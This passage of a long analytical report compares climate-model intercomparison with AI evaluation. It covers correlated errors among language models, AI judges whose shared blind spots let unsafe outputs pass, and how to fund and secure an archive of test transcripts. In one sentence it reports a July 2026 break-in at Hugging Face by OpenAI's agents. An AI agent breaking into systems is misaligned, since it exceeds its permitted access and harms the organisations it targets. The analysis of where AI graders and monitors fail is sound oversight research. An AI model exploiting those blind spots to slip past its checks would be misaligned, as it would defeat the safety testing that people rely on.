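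Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, recovered many of these relationships from model output alone. They used control runs to measure how similar each pair of models was in its patterns of surface temperature or rainfall, then grouped the most similar models step by step into a tree. Models from the same institution ended up close together, as did models that shared an atmosphere component and successive versions of one model. A 2013 sequel by Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, found that most CMIP5 models were strongly tied to their predecessors. The new generation also agreed better with observations, so a model can improve a good deal while remaining similar to its predecessors.

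Kuma (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, instead used the published literature to trace the code ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, and sorted them into 12 main families. The study found that the problem had grown in CMIP6 because more of the runs came from variants of the same model. According to a summary in Eos, giving every model equal weight may count some pieces of code several times.

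### How many independent models there are

A simple formula shows how much shared errors matter. Let N models estimate the same quantity, let s² be the variance of each model's error, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two models. The variance of the error in their average is

(1/N²) × [N s² + N(N − 1) r s²] = s² × (1 + (N − 1)r)/N

For n independent models it would be s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

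n = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

| Models (N) | Correlation (r) | Effective number (n) | Upper limit, however many models join (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 30 | None |
| 30 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

There is an upper limit because averaging removes only the errors that differ between models. If each model is typically wrong by 1°C, the average of 30 models would typically be wrong by 0.18°C if their errors were independent, and by 0.57°C if the correlation between their errors were r = 0.3.

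The spread between the models does not show this. With r = 0.3, the standard deviation across the models would be about 0.84°C, because the shared error shifts them all together. Dividing 0.84 by √30 would give an uncertainty of 0.15°C, which is too small by a factor of nearly four.

The formula assumes that all the models have errors of similar size and that the analyst takes a simple average. If some pairs of models are more alike than others, r can be the average correlation, although a weighted average of the models may then be more accurate. Estimating r is the hardest part, because calculating errors requires knowing the truth. For the climate of 2100, scientists have to assume that models with similar errors today will have similar errors then.

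The word "independent" also causes confusion. Annan and Hargreaves (2017) argue that any discussion has to start from a clear definition, and they use the statistical one. Two models that both simulate the Earth well will agree because they are both right, so a correlation between their outputs is not a problem, and the formula should use the correlation between their errors.

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated the effective number for 24 CMIP3 models. They compared simulations of 1979–1999 with observations for 35 quantities, such as rainfall and wind, and mapped each model's errors. Every model's map of rainfall errors resembled the average map for all the models, with correlations from 52% to 81%. To look for further similarity, they subtracted the part of each model's errors that matched the average, then calculated the effective number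 by two methods. The first gave about 7.5 and the second 9. Without the subtraction, the first method gave only three to four.

Models from the same centre explained little of this. Removing six of them raised the effective number by less than 10%. The remaining similarity probably comes from what nearly all centres have in common, such as similar grid sizes and approximations. A 25th model of the same kind would have added 1% to 1.5% more information, compared with 4.2% if the models had been independent.

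These estimates are not directly comparable with the table above. The method that gave 7.5 counts distinct patterns of error. For N models with equal pairwise correlation r, it gives N/(1 + (N − 1)r²), which is about 8 when N = 30 and r = 0.3. The average of those 30 models, however, is only as accurate as the average of three independent models. A paper that publishes an "effective number" therefore needs to say what it measures.

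Averaging still helps because the errors that models don't share tend to cancel. In the example above, averaging reduced the typical error from 1°C to 0.57°C, but adding more similar models could not have reduced it below 0.55°C.

### Weighting by skill and independence

If some models are near copies and others are poor, analysts can give them less weight. In 2017 Knutti and colleagues proposed a formula that does both at once, and Lukas Brunner and colleagues applied it to CMIP6 in 2020:

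wᵢ ∝ exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)), summed over every other model j

Dᵢ is the distance between model i and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. The numerator is small for a model far from the observations, and the denominator is large for a model close to many others. The analyst chooses σ_D and σ_S, which set how far apart counts as "far".

For example, suppose model B is an exact copy of model A, and model C is unlike either. A and B each have a denominator of 1 + 1 = 2, and C's is 1. If all three are equally good, A and B share the weight that one model would have received. In the last row of the table, A and B also match the observations less well than C. Their distance from the observations is σ_D, giving a numerator of 0.37, while C's distance is half that, giving 0.78.

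| | A | B | C | Average warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected warming | 5°C | 5°C | 3°C | |
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.3°C |
| Independence only | 25% | 25% | 50% | 4.0°C |
| Independence and skill | 16% | 16% | 68% | 3.6°C |

The result depends on the two σ values. If σ_D is very small, nearly all the weight goes to one model, and if it is very large, skill hardly matters. Brunner's group tested the method by treating each of a set of CMIP5 models in turn as the real world and checking whether weighted CMIP6 models predicted its future better than unweighted ones. On average, weighting improved skill by about 17%. However, CMIP5 and CMIP6 models are related and may share errors that the real climate does not have, which weakens the test. Weighting also can't correct a mistake that every model makes.

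### The CMIP6 models that warmed too much

CMIP6 showed that similar models can bias an average. In 2020 Mark Zelinka and colleagues calculated the climate sensitivity of 27 CMIP6 models and found a range of 1.8°C to 5.6°C, with ten models above 4.5°C. The top of the CMIP5 range had been 4.7°C. Zelinka's team traced the increase mainly to clouds outside the tropics, which thinned or shrank more with warming than they had in CMIP5.

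Some of the most sensitive models were closely related. Scientists built UKESM1 on top of the Met Office's HadGEM3-GC3.1, and both had sensitivities above 5°C. A simple average counts their shared cloud formulas twice.

For its 2013 report, the IPCC based its projections of global temperature largely on the range of the CMIP5 models. It used a different method with CMIP6 for its 2021 report. It estimated climate sensitivity from the physics of individual processes, the measured warming since the nineteenth century and evidence of ancient climates, without directly using the models' own sensitivities. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. To project future temperatures, it combined CMIP6 projections that other studies had adjusted to fit past warming with results from a much simpler climate model that was set to match the assessed sensitivity.

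| Method | Warming by 2081–2100 under very high emissions, relative to 1995–2014 |
|---|---|
| Simple average of CMIP6 models | 4.1°C |
| Brunner's weighted average | 3.7°C |
| IPCC's 2021 assessment | 3.5°C |

The IPCC still used the very sensitive models for regional effects. Many of its maps show the effects of a given amount of warming, such as 2°C, whenever that occurs. A model that warms too fast reaches 2°C too early, but its simulated rainfall at that point may still be useful. In 2022, however, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues warned in *Nature* that many studies of climate impacts were still averaging all the models equally.

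The IPCC could correct the average only because it had evidence from outside the models. Comparing the models with each other could not have shown which end of the range was wrong.

### Shared errors in language models

Developers of most frontier AI models don't publish their training data or code, so outsiders can't trace the models' ancestry. They can look for signs of shared ancestry by comparing the models' mistakes. Correct answers are less useful for this, because two accurate models will give many of the same ones even if they are unrelated.

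Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 349 AI models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, Stanford's HELM. When two models were both wrong on HELM, they had chosen the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. On the other leaderboard the figure was 42%, compared with about 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

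The researchers then had 20 AI models rate job applicants. In a simulated market, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have been left out. Part of the difference is legitimate, since a poorly qualified applicant should rank low everywhere, but a qualified applicant whom the models all misjudge is also rejected everywhere.

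Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Two models that each get 80% of five-option questions right would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ¼ = 65% of them. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.4. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy.

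Studies published in 2026 extended this to newer models and to panels of AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine judges with the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 language questions. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two answers was better and checked their choices against reference labels.

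| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine judges from seven model families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three models on pairs of answers about safety | 0.60 | 1.4 |

Both studies used the effective-number formula given above. Adding more judges helps very little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges gave only about two effective votes. These numbers describe how much independent information a panel provides but, as Hossain and colleagues point out, don't predict how often its majority vote is right.

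A high correlation means that the second and third opinions add little to the first, not that the judges are worse. The frontier judges were right on about 92% of the general questions, compared with 63% for the small ones. On the safety questions, the three judges averaged 71%, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

### Reasons for caution about the numbers

Some of the measured similarity may come from errors in the test rather than in the models. When the answer key is wrong on a question, good models will all give the correct answer and all be marked wrong. If 4% of the labels in a set of paired answers were wrong, and two judges independently made mistakes on 4% of the pairs, both would score about 92%. Their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46, not far below the 0.56 for the three frontier judges. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong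 labels on their panel of small models and found it minor, but wrong labels matter more for accurate judges, which make few real errors.

Similar habits can also look like similar knowledge. If two models tend to pick option A when they are guessing, they will share some wrong answers by chance. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined 24 models and found that a preference for certain letters was the largest pattern beyond overall skill. But that pattern came mostly from one small model, so it probably explains little of the similarity among frontier models.

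Correlated forecasting errors also need careful interpretation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But if two forecasters working separately each give a 70% chance to an event that doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.7. Even excellent forecasters would therefore have highly correlated errors by this measure.

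Together, the studies are strong evidence that leading models share many mistakes, because the pattern appears with different tests and measures. The exact value of r for a particular safety test is much less certain.

### Where the similarity comes from

The most obvious cause is overlapping training data. Developers draw on large collections of web text such as Common Crawl (*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, 2026). *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek the same ten yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems. All four leaned the same way on the same features, which the paper attributes to the web text they have in common.

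Developers also train models on the output of other models. For example, s1 learned from a Google model's reasoning. The student can pick up the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. Using several teachers may not solve this, because *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different leading models often give very similar answers even to open-ended questions. *The One-Word Census* (2026) reports the criticism that between 20% and 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers also passed that study's test for similarity, although some of the effect remained under a stricter test.

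A third possible cause is that developers use similar methods. Most build the same type of neural network, train it to predict the next token and then adjust it with human or AI feedback. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models adjusted in this way. However, when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with one common feedback method, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found that this later training could bring out and strengthen similar answers but did not introduce them, and concluded that models probably learn them earlier, from the original training text.

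If they are right, a developer can't make its model much more independent by changing the final stages of training. Nobody has settled the question, because a proper test would require training several large models that differ only in their data.

Outsiders can still draw family trees of models from their outputs. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) grouped language models by their wrong answers, much as Masson and Knutti grouped climate models by their output. Comparing wrong answers can also raise questions about undisclosed links. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

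### When one model grades another

Testers often use an AI model as a grader, as Anthropic did in its 2025 exercise with OpenAI. A grader that shares the tested model's mistakes will mark some of them as correct.

Kim and colleagues measured this by using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. Grading a new model with an older one could therefore understate its progress.

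Goel and colleagues found that nine models used as graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. In one case, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen series judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known answers, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

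In a safety test this could favour one developer. For example, two models might each give 100 harmful replies, and the grader might normally catch 90% of such replies. If the grader shares the first model's blind spot on 40 of its replies, it will miss those and catch 0.9 × 60 = 54 of the rest. If it has a blind spot for only ten of the second model's replies, it will catch 0.9 × 90 = 81. The second model would appear 50% more harmful, although both gave the same number of harmful replies.

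Using a different company's model as the grader helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between frontier and small open models was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on general questions. But the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three best judges (91.5% against 93.3%), so a more independent panel can be less accurate.

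Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of grader and tested model against known correct answers. Under a common protocol, people would need to grade a sample of each developer's transcripts, because a sample from one developer wouldn't show how the grader treats the others.

### What agreement and disagreement can show

When two models give different answers to a factual question, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement remains useful however alike the models are. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

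Disagreement among the models can help a lawyer find mistakes. The best model was wrong on 9.5% of the questions, and all 15 were wrong on 1.6%, so at least one other model was right on the remaining 7.9%. A lawyer who checked every question on which the models disagreed would therefore have had the chance to catch at least 83% of the best model's mistakes (7.9/9.5). The lawyer would also have had to check many questions that the best model got right, because disagreement doesn't show which answer is correct.

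Agreement that something is safe is much weaker evidence when the models share blind spots. Suppose five AI models review plans for handling dangerous chemicals, and each misses 10% of unsafe plans. If their mistakes were independent, all five would miss only one in 100,000 unsafe plans (0.1⁵). If half of each model's misses came from a blind spot that all five share, they would all miss about 5% of unsafe plans, 5,000 times as many. A sixth model with the same blind spot would miss those plans too.

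Similarly, if five developers' models all pass a common safety test, the models may all be safe, or they may all behave badly in a kind of situation that no developer or grader thought to look for. Climate scientists used measured warming and evidence from the ice ages to discover that some of their models were too sensitive. For AI, the nearest equivalents to this evidence are human graders, reports of harm from real use, and tests by people who work differently from the developers.

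Developers could at least let others measure how alike their models are by publishing every answer, as the leaderboards that Kim's and Goel's groups studied had done.

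## The shared archive, its funding and its political exposure

Published model results are useful only while somebody stores them and keeps the servers running. CMIP's organisers have faced this problem since the 1990s, when all their data fitted on one laboratory's computers. The archive now spans several continents, but it has seldom had secure funding for its daily operation, and American climate policy has added to the uncertainty since 2025.

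### From one laboratory to 30 nodes

For AMIP and the first phases of CMIP, modelling centres mailed hard drives to Livermore or sent files over the internet. Staff there converted the data to one format and put them on a server for registered researchers. CMIP3 still depended on that one site, where the hardware sometimes failed. By 2009 users had downloaded about 470 TB from it, 12 times the size of the archive.

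The organisers could see that the CMIP5 archive would be too big for Livermore to host alone. In December 2008, as Durack and colleagues recount, the programme there signed an agreement to build the Earth System Grid Federation (ESGF) with two European data centres, DKRZ and the British Atmospheric Data Centre, now part of the Centre for Environmental Data Analysis (CEDA). Each modelling centre would publish its data at the most convenient site, or "node", and the large nodes would copy data from each other. At the height of interest in CMIP5, 30 nodes were publishing data.

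Denvil, Ames and colleagues, in *Coordinating an operational data distribution network for CMIP6 data*, describe what happens to a dataset in this network:

1. Checking. A program compares each file's variable names, dates, labels and file name with CMIP's rules. A file that fails can't enter the archive.
2. Publication. The node gives the dataset a version number, which is simply a date, and publishes a record of its location and checksum.
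3. Search. Some nodes keep an index of these records and copy new entries from each other within a couple of minutes, so a user gets the same results from any of them.
4. Replication. A data centre that wants its own copy downloads the files, verifies their checksums and publishes the copy as a replica.
5. Correction. If somebody finds a fault, the modelling centre records it, the nodes withdraw the original and the replicas, and the centre publishes a new version for the others to copy.

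In tests, a node with the recommended equipment could receive about 25 TB a day. At that rate, copying all 16 PB of CMIP6 would take 640 days, and few nodes had that equipment. Each large node therefore keeps only the data that its own users want most.

CMIP6 has fewer spare copies than CMIP5. The 1.5 PB of CMIP5 data take up 5.3 PB across the network, an average of 3.5 copies, while the 16 PB of CMIP6 data take up 27.5 PB, an average of 1.7. If no CMIP6 dataset had more than two copies, 28% of the data would have only one. Some datasets have three or more, so the actual share must be higher. Modelling centres are supposed to keep their own backups, often on tape, but users can't download those.

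### Many projects, little money for operations

The ESGF has never had a single budget. The US Department of Energy paid for much of the American work, the European Commission supported a project of 30 institutions in 15 countries until it ended in 2023, and other nodes relied on national funds. When planning for CMIP6 began in 2013, the network's leaders worried that they could not provide uninterrupted service to perhaps several thousand users, and they did not expect anyone to fund it.

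They formed a team of node managers, which ran five rehearsals between January and June 2018. Each lasted about a month, and the first four added these steps:

| Rehearsal | Test data | New steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 GB | Check, publish, search and download |
| 2 | 20 GB | Connect to the citation and documentation services |
| 3 | 400 GB | Copy data between nodes and record errors |
| 4 | 1.5 TB | Withdraw a dataset and publish a new version |

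In the first rehearsal, some files failed the checks because two programs used inconsistent lists of terms. In the third, most sites couldn't get the download-counting software to work, and its developers later replaced it. The rehearsals let the team fix these problems before most of the real data arrived. But the team could only recommend that nodes get better equipment, not require it.

In 2020 developers began to rebuild the archive's software, much of which was ageing and hard to maintain and keep secure. CMIP first planned to launch the replacement in July 2025, but it was not ready for CMIP7 data until 4 June 2026. In April 2025 CMIP had closed the CMIP6 archive to new data so that its "scarce resources" could go into the new system.

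The changeover made data harder to find. According to ESGF, from 28 May 2025 the American nodes had one search index and the European and Australian nodes had another, and neither covered everything. A researcher who searched only one could easily conclude that a dataset didn't exist. The new system also has two indexes, but it keeps them synchronised. CMIP has no plans to add CMIP3 and CMIP5 to them, though researchers will still be able to get the older data by separate routes.

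In April 2026 Dunne told the WCRP's scientific committee that concerns continued about the governance and sustainability of the ESGF, the network that stores CMIP's data. He also pointed out that neither CMIP nor the WCRP has a formal agreement with the network. If a node's funders lost interest, CMIP's committees would have to rely on goodwill.

### Trouble at all three founding centres

In 2025 each of the three centres that had founded the ESGF either lost data or closed its node.

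DKRZ lost data early in the year, including many regional climate simulations based on CMIP5. CORDEX (2025), the project that coordinated those simulations, reported that about 20,000 datasets, totaling more than 200 TB, were still missing after recovery work. Many had no replica, so CORDEX asked researchers to look for copies on their own computers.

Livermore shut down its node on 29 July. The node had held the most complete collection of CMIP6 data, but its hardware had reached the end of its life. Staff had already copied more than 7 PB to the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories, and CMIP expected no loss of data.

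CEDA had what it called a "data incident" on 18 November and had recovered over 1.6 PB within about a month, according to its *Data Incident Christmas Update* (2025). Oak Ridge sent back 790 TB of CMIP6 data in 27 hours, at 8.1 GB per second, through equipment designed for moving large scientific datasets. European sites supplied another 100 TB at about 0.5 GB per second. At that speed, the Oak Ridge data would have taken 18 days. CEDA had to retrieve the rest from its own tapes.

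The network had also coped with an earlier shutdown, in October 2013, when Livermore's servers went offline and centres in Germany, Britain, France and Sweden took over the network's central services (DKRZ, 2013). The copies and spare capacity worked in that case, but CORDEX's data had fewer copies, and some may be permanently lost.

### Changes in American climate science

Livermore's closure has a technical explanation, but other changes in the United States since early 2025 have been political, and some have already taken effect. In February 2025 the Trump administration reportedly ordered government scientists to stop work on the IPCC's reports, and US officials did not attend an IPCC meeting in China (The Japan Times, 2025). In April the US Global Change Research Program lost funding for work on the National Climate Assessment, the country's main climate report, and the administration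 dismissed all of the report's authors (Eos, 2025).

In January 2026 President Trump ordered his government to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. UNESCO's oceanographic commission is one of the WCRP's three sponsors, although the United States has belonged to the commission before without being a UNESCO member.

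Congress did not enact the administration's deepest proposed cuts. According to ProPublica, one proposal would have cut funding for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) by 27% and for its research office, which includes the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, by about three-quarters. The 2026 budget request would have abolished the office, and Eos quoted a line in it that set funding for NOAA's climate research at $0.

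Proposed budgets would also have ended the climate work of E3SM, the Department of Energy's Earth system model. Undark (2025) said it was unclear how this would happen in practice, but some information had already disappeared from the model's website.

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to dismantle the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. Energy Connects' *Trump Administration Aims to Dismantle Key Climate Research Hub* reports that the centre has more than 800 employees and received $123 million in core federal funding in 2025. Closing it would affect more than one entry in CMIP, because other countries use its code. The Norwegian model NorESM, for example, grew out of the centre's model.

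A proposed budget cut can weaken a modelling centre even if Congress rejects it. Scientists who might lose their jobs look for others, and a director who doesn't know next year's budget can't easily commit to simulating hundreds of years. In *Trump cuts threaten US role in global climate modeling*, Harvey (2026) reported in March that some American agencies planned to contribute to CMIP7 despite staff cuts and reorganisations, while others might withdraw entirely. Livermore's intercomparison work continued, though, and in May 2026 developers released a new version of CMOR, the programme's software for converting model output.

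European centres have tried to reduce the risk to existing data. DKRZ reported in late 2025 that they were copying up to 1 PB of CMIP6 data held only on American nodes. The European Space Agency hosts CMIP's project office in Europe, so American budget decisions can't close it.

Replicas protect only existing results. If the Princeton laboratory closed, a researcher could still download its CMIP6 simulations from Hamburg, but nobody there could extend them by 30 years, add a missing variable or correct a fault in the model. The archive can replace a lost node fairly quickly, whereas replacing a lost modelling centre would take years.

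### What an AI archive would hold

An AI archive would keep the AI models' answers and transcripts, the settings for each test, the graders' marks and whatever files later rescoring would need, such as those that agents changed. The volume would be small. The following figures are invented but plausible for one AI model:

| Material | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 5,000 short answers of 2,000 tokens | 10 million |
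| 1,000 agent runs of 1 million tokens | 1 billion |
| 20 simulated network attacks of 100 million tokens | 2 billion |

A token takes up about four bytes, so the roughly 3 billion tokens for each model would need 12 GB. If six developers each released four models a year, the archive would grow by about 290 GB a year, which would fit on a laptop. CMIP6 is about 55,000 times as large as one year's data. Even if the agents' saved files made the AI archive a hundred times bigger, a year's data would take up less space than CMIP3.

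Every host could therefore store the full archive, which no ESGF node can do with CMIP6. Most of the money would pay for staff to check submissions, remove personal details, vet researchers and answer questions. Twenty people at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $5 million a year.

Hazardous transcripts would be harder to store safely, because each extra copy protects against loss but increases the risk of theft. The hosts could encrypt these transcripts and split the key into three parts held in different countries, any two of which would decrypt the transcripts. No government could then read or publish them alone, and the archive could survive the loss of one host.

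Each host could also publish checksums for all its files, including the secret ones. If a host altered or deleted a transcript, perhaps under pressure from a developer, anyone could see that its list no longer matched the other hosts' lists.

A data centre like DKRZ would be a good host for ordinary transcripts because it has decades of experience in keeping research data and has no AI model to sell. It is less suited to storing instructions for attacking computer networks. Hugging Face already carries results from Every Eval Ever, but its terms or owners could change, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that it is also a target. The host could rehearse first, as the ESGF did, using harmless dummy transcripts, including a faulty one to practise withdrawing.

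### Government testing bodies and changes of policy

Government AI institutes could look after the hazardous material, since some of their staff already work with classified information. But the British and American governments both changed their institutes' aims in 2025.

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In 2026 the institute was still testing rival AI models on its cyber ranges.

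The American institute changed more. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and the institute's director left soon afterwards. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and tasked it with testing AI models for national security risks, and also with guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

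In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison that found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The finding may well be right, but readers in other countries had reason to be wary of it because CAISI's duties include promoting American industry. An archive hosted only by CAISI would have the same problem.

CAISI, the American institute, was still testing AI models in late 2026. Congress had allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, while Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its own institute.

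Neither government closed its institute, but the change in subject matter is probably the greater worry for a long-running archive. If the British institute had added a test for racial bias to a common core in 2024, it might have dropped the test after one round under the new policy of 2025, and nobody could have measured progress from one result. The AMIP experiment has lasted since 1989 partly because no single government decides what CMIP keeps. If institutes in several countries could each keep a core test going, one government's change of policy would not end the series.

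### Who would pay

Public money is attractive because governments don't usually sell AI models and the public benefits from the results, but it exposes the archive to political control. A government can influence an archive by cutting its budget, appointing a new director or telling it to leave out tests that embarrass a national company. Research grants also end after a few years and, as with the ESGF, may pay for new software but not for running the service.

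AI developers could easily afford the $5 million. If six of them paid equal fees, each would owe about $830,000 a year, and the archive would lose a sixth of its income if one left. If they paid in proportion to revenue, and one company earned half of the industry's revenue, its departure would cost the archive half its income. That company could influence the archive without making a threat, because the director would know that a very critical report might lead it to leave. Equal fees would be safer for the archive but a burden for a small developer.

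A law could make the fees compulsory. After the Enron accounting scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The listed companies have to pay for the board, so they can't punish it by withdrawing their money. It is still exposed to politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a provision to abolish the board, although the provision failed in the Senate. Companies can also gain influence in ways other than funding, such as hiring an archive's best staff.

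An endowment would avoid the yearly negotiation. If the archive spent 4% of its endowment each year, it would need $125 million to pay $5 million a year indefinitely. Donors would have the most influence at the start, when they chose the trustees and wrote the rules, and a mistake in either could last for decades.

An archive with several funders depends less on any one of them. The Worldwide Protein Data Bank, which stores the structures of proteins, has sites in the United States, Europe and Japan. Each site has its own funders, and since 2003 a formal agreement has committed the sites to maintaining a single archive. An AI archive could work similarly, with a government funding each site and developers paying a compulsory fee towards checking submissions. No funder would then provide enough money to control the archive, and it could stay open if any one of them left.

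If the archive has several funders, each may add conditions until it can publish very little, or each may assume that another will pay for repairs. Philanthropists can also have conflicts of interest. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind SFF, which is offering the prize for helping laboratories inspect each other, was an early investor in Anthropic. An archive that took such money would have to disclose its donors' shareholdings and keep the donors out of decisions about which results to publish.

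A written agreement between the hosts of an AI archive would be worth signing before the first transcript arrives, while they are still on good terms. It could require a departing host to give a year's notice, pay for moving its data and hand over its part of the encryption key. Without an agreement, the remaining hosts might have to look for replicas after one had left.

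## How comparison results reach international assessment reports

In August 2021 the IPCC reported that human activity had warmed the Earth's surface by about 1.07°C between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s. The estimate comes from the report's chapter on human influence, and much of the evidence for it came from CMIP6 simulations.

### One estimate, from simulation to report

Modellers apply every outside influence at once in a historical run, so the run can't show why the planet warmed. One of CMIP6's specialist projects therefore asked centres to repeat the period since 1850 with only natural influences, such as volcanic eruptions, and separately with only greenhouse gases or only aerosols. With natural influences alone, the simulated planet hardly warmed.

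In 2021 Nathan Gillett and colleagues published a study that used archived output from 13 of the models. Some of those models warm too much, so the researchers did not take the simulated warming at face value. They fitted the simulations to the measured temperatures with an equation of this kind:

observed = β₁ × (greenhouse gases) + β₂ × (other human influences) + β₃ × (natural influences) + chance variation

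Each term in brackets is the temperature change that the models simulate for that influence, and each β is a scaling factor. If the models respond too strongly to greenhouse gases, β₁ is below 1. For example, if a model simulates 1.5°C of warming from an influence and its β is 0.7, the estimate becomes 1.05°C. If the plausible range for a β excludes zero, scientists say they have detected that influence. The measurements therefore largely determine the size of the warming pattern that the models supply. Gillett's group estimated human-caused warming at 0.9 to 1.3°C.

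The IPCC chapter compares this study with two others that used different methods, and gives a range of 0.8 to 1.3°C, wide enough to cover the 90% ranges of all three. It rates this range only "likely", a lower level of confidence than each study gave for its own range. The caution was justified, because an error common to all three methods would not have widened any of their ranges.

"Likely" has a fixed meaning in IPCC reports:

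| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Extremely likely | At least 95% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |

Authors can also state their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. An AI report could use the same terms, but its authors would struggle to justify a probability if each company tested its model differently.

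Some people take part in more than one of these steps. Gillett led the study and coordinated the chapter with Veronika Eyring, who had chaired the CMIP Panel while it planned CMIP6. Outside review is the main safeguard. Experts and governments sent more than 78,000 comments on drafts of the 2021 report, and the IPCC published the authors' replies. This overlap would be a bigger problem for an AI report, because many of the people who understand the tests best work for the companies that build the models.

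Readers can also check the chapter's figures. CEDA, the British data centre, hosts the data behind many of them, and DKRZ in Hamburg keeps a fixed copy of the CMIP6 data that the report used. Without that copy, a reader might unknowingly download a corrected dataset and get a different result. ESMValTool, the shared analysis software, includes recipes for several of the chapter's figures. One plots measured temperatures against the full historical runs and the runs with natural influences only.

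### Line-by-line approval

Governments first take part as reviewers. According to dpa-AFX's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten* (2026), scientists write the reports, but government representatives approve the short summaries for policymakers, often after long arguments over particular phrases. All the governments then recognise the findings as a factual basis.

Governments can weaken a summary or remove material from it. In 2014 they removed graphs that grouped countries by income from the summary of the report on cutting emissions, although the graphs stayed in the full report. But a government that has approved a sentence about human influence can hardly dismiss it later as the opinion of a few scientists.

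### The price of a shared timetable

The arrangement gives IPCC authors comparable results from dozens of models, without their having to run any. It gives CMIP a deadline and lets modelling centres tell the governments that fund them why the experiments matter. But governments set that deadline, and they may disagree about it for years.

They have still not agreed when to publish the three main reports of the Seventh Assessment, although the cycle began in July 2023. The IPCC's leaders proposed publishing all of them in 2028, in time for the Paris Agreement's global stocktake, which ends late that year. Six consecutive meetings failed to settle the question. At the sixth, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates narrowed the choice to four options, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists:

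| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

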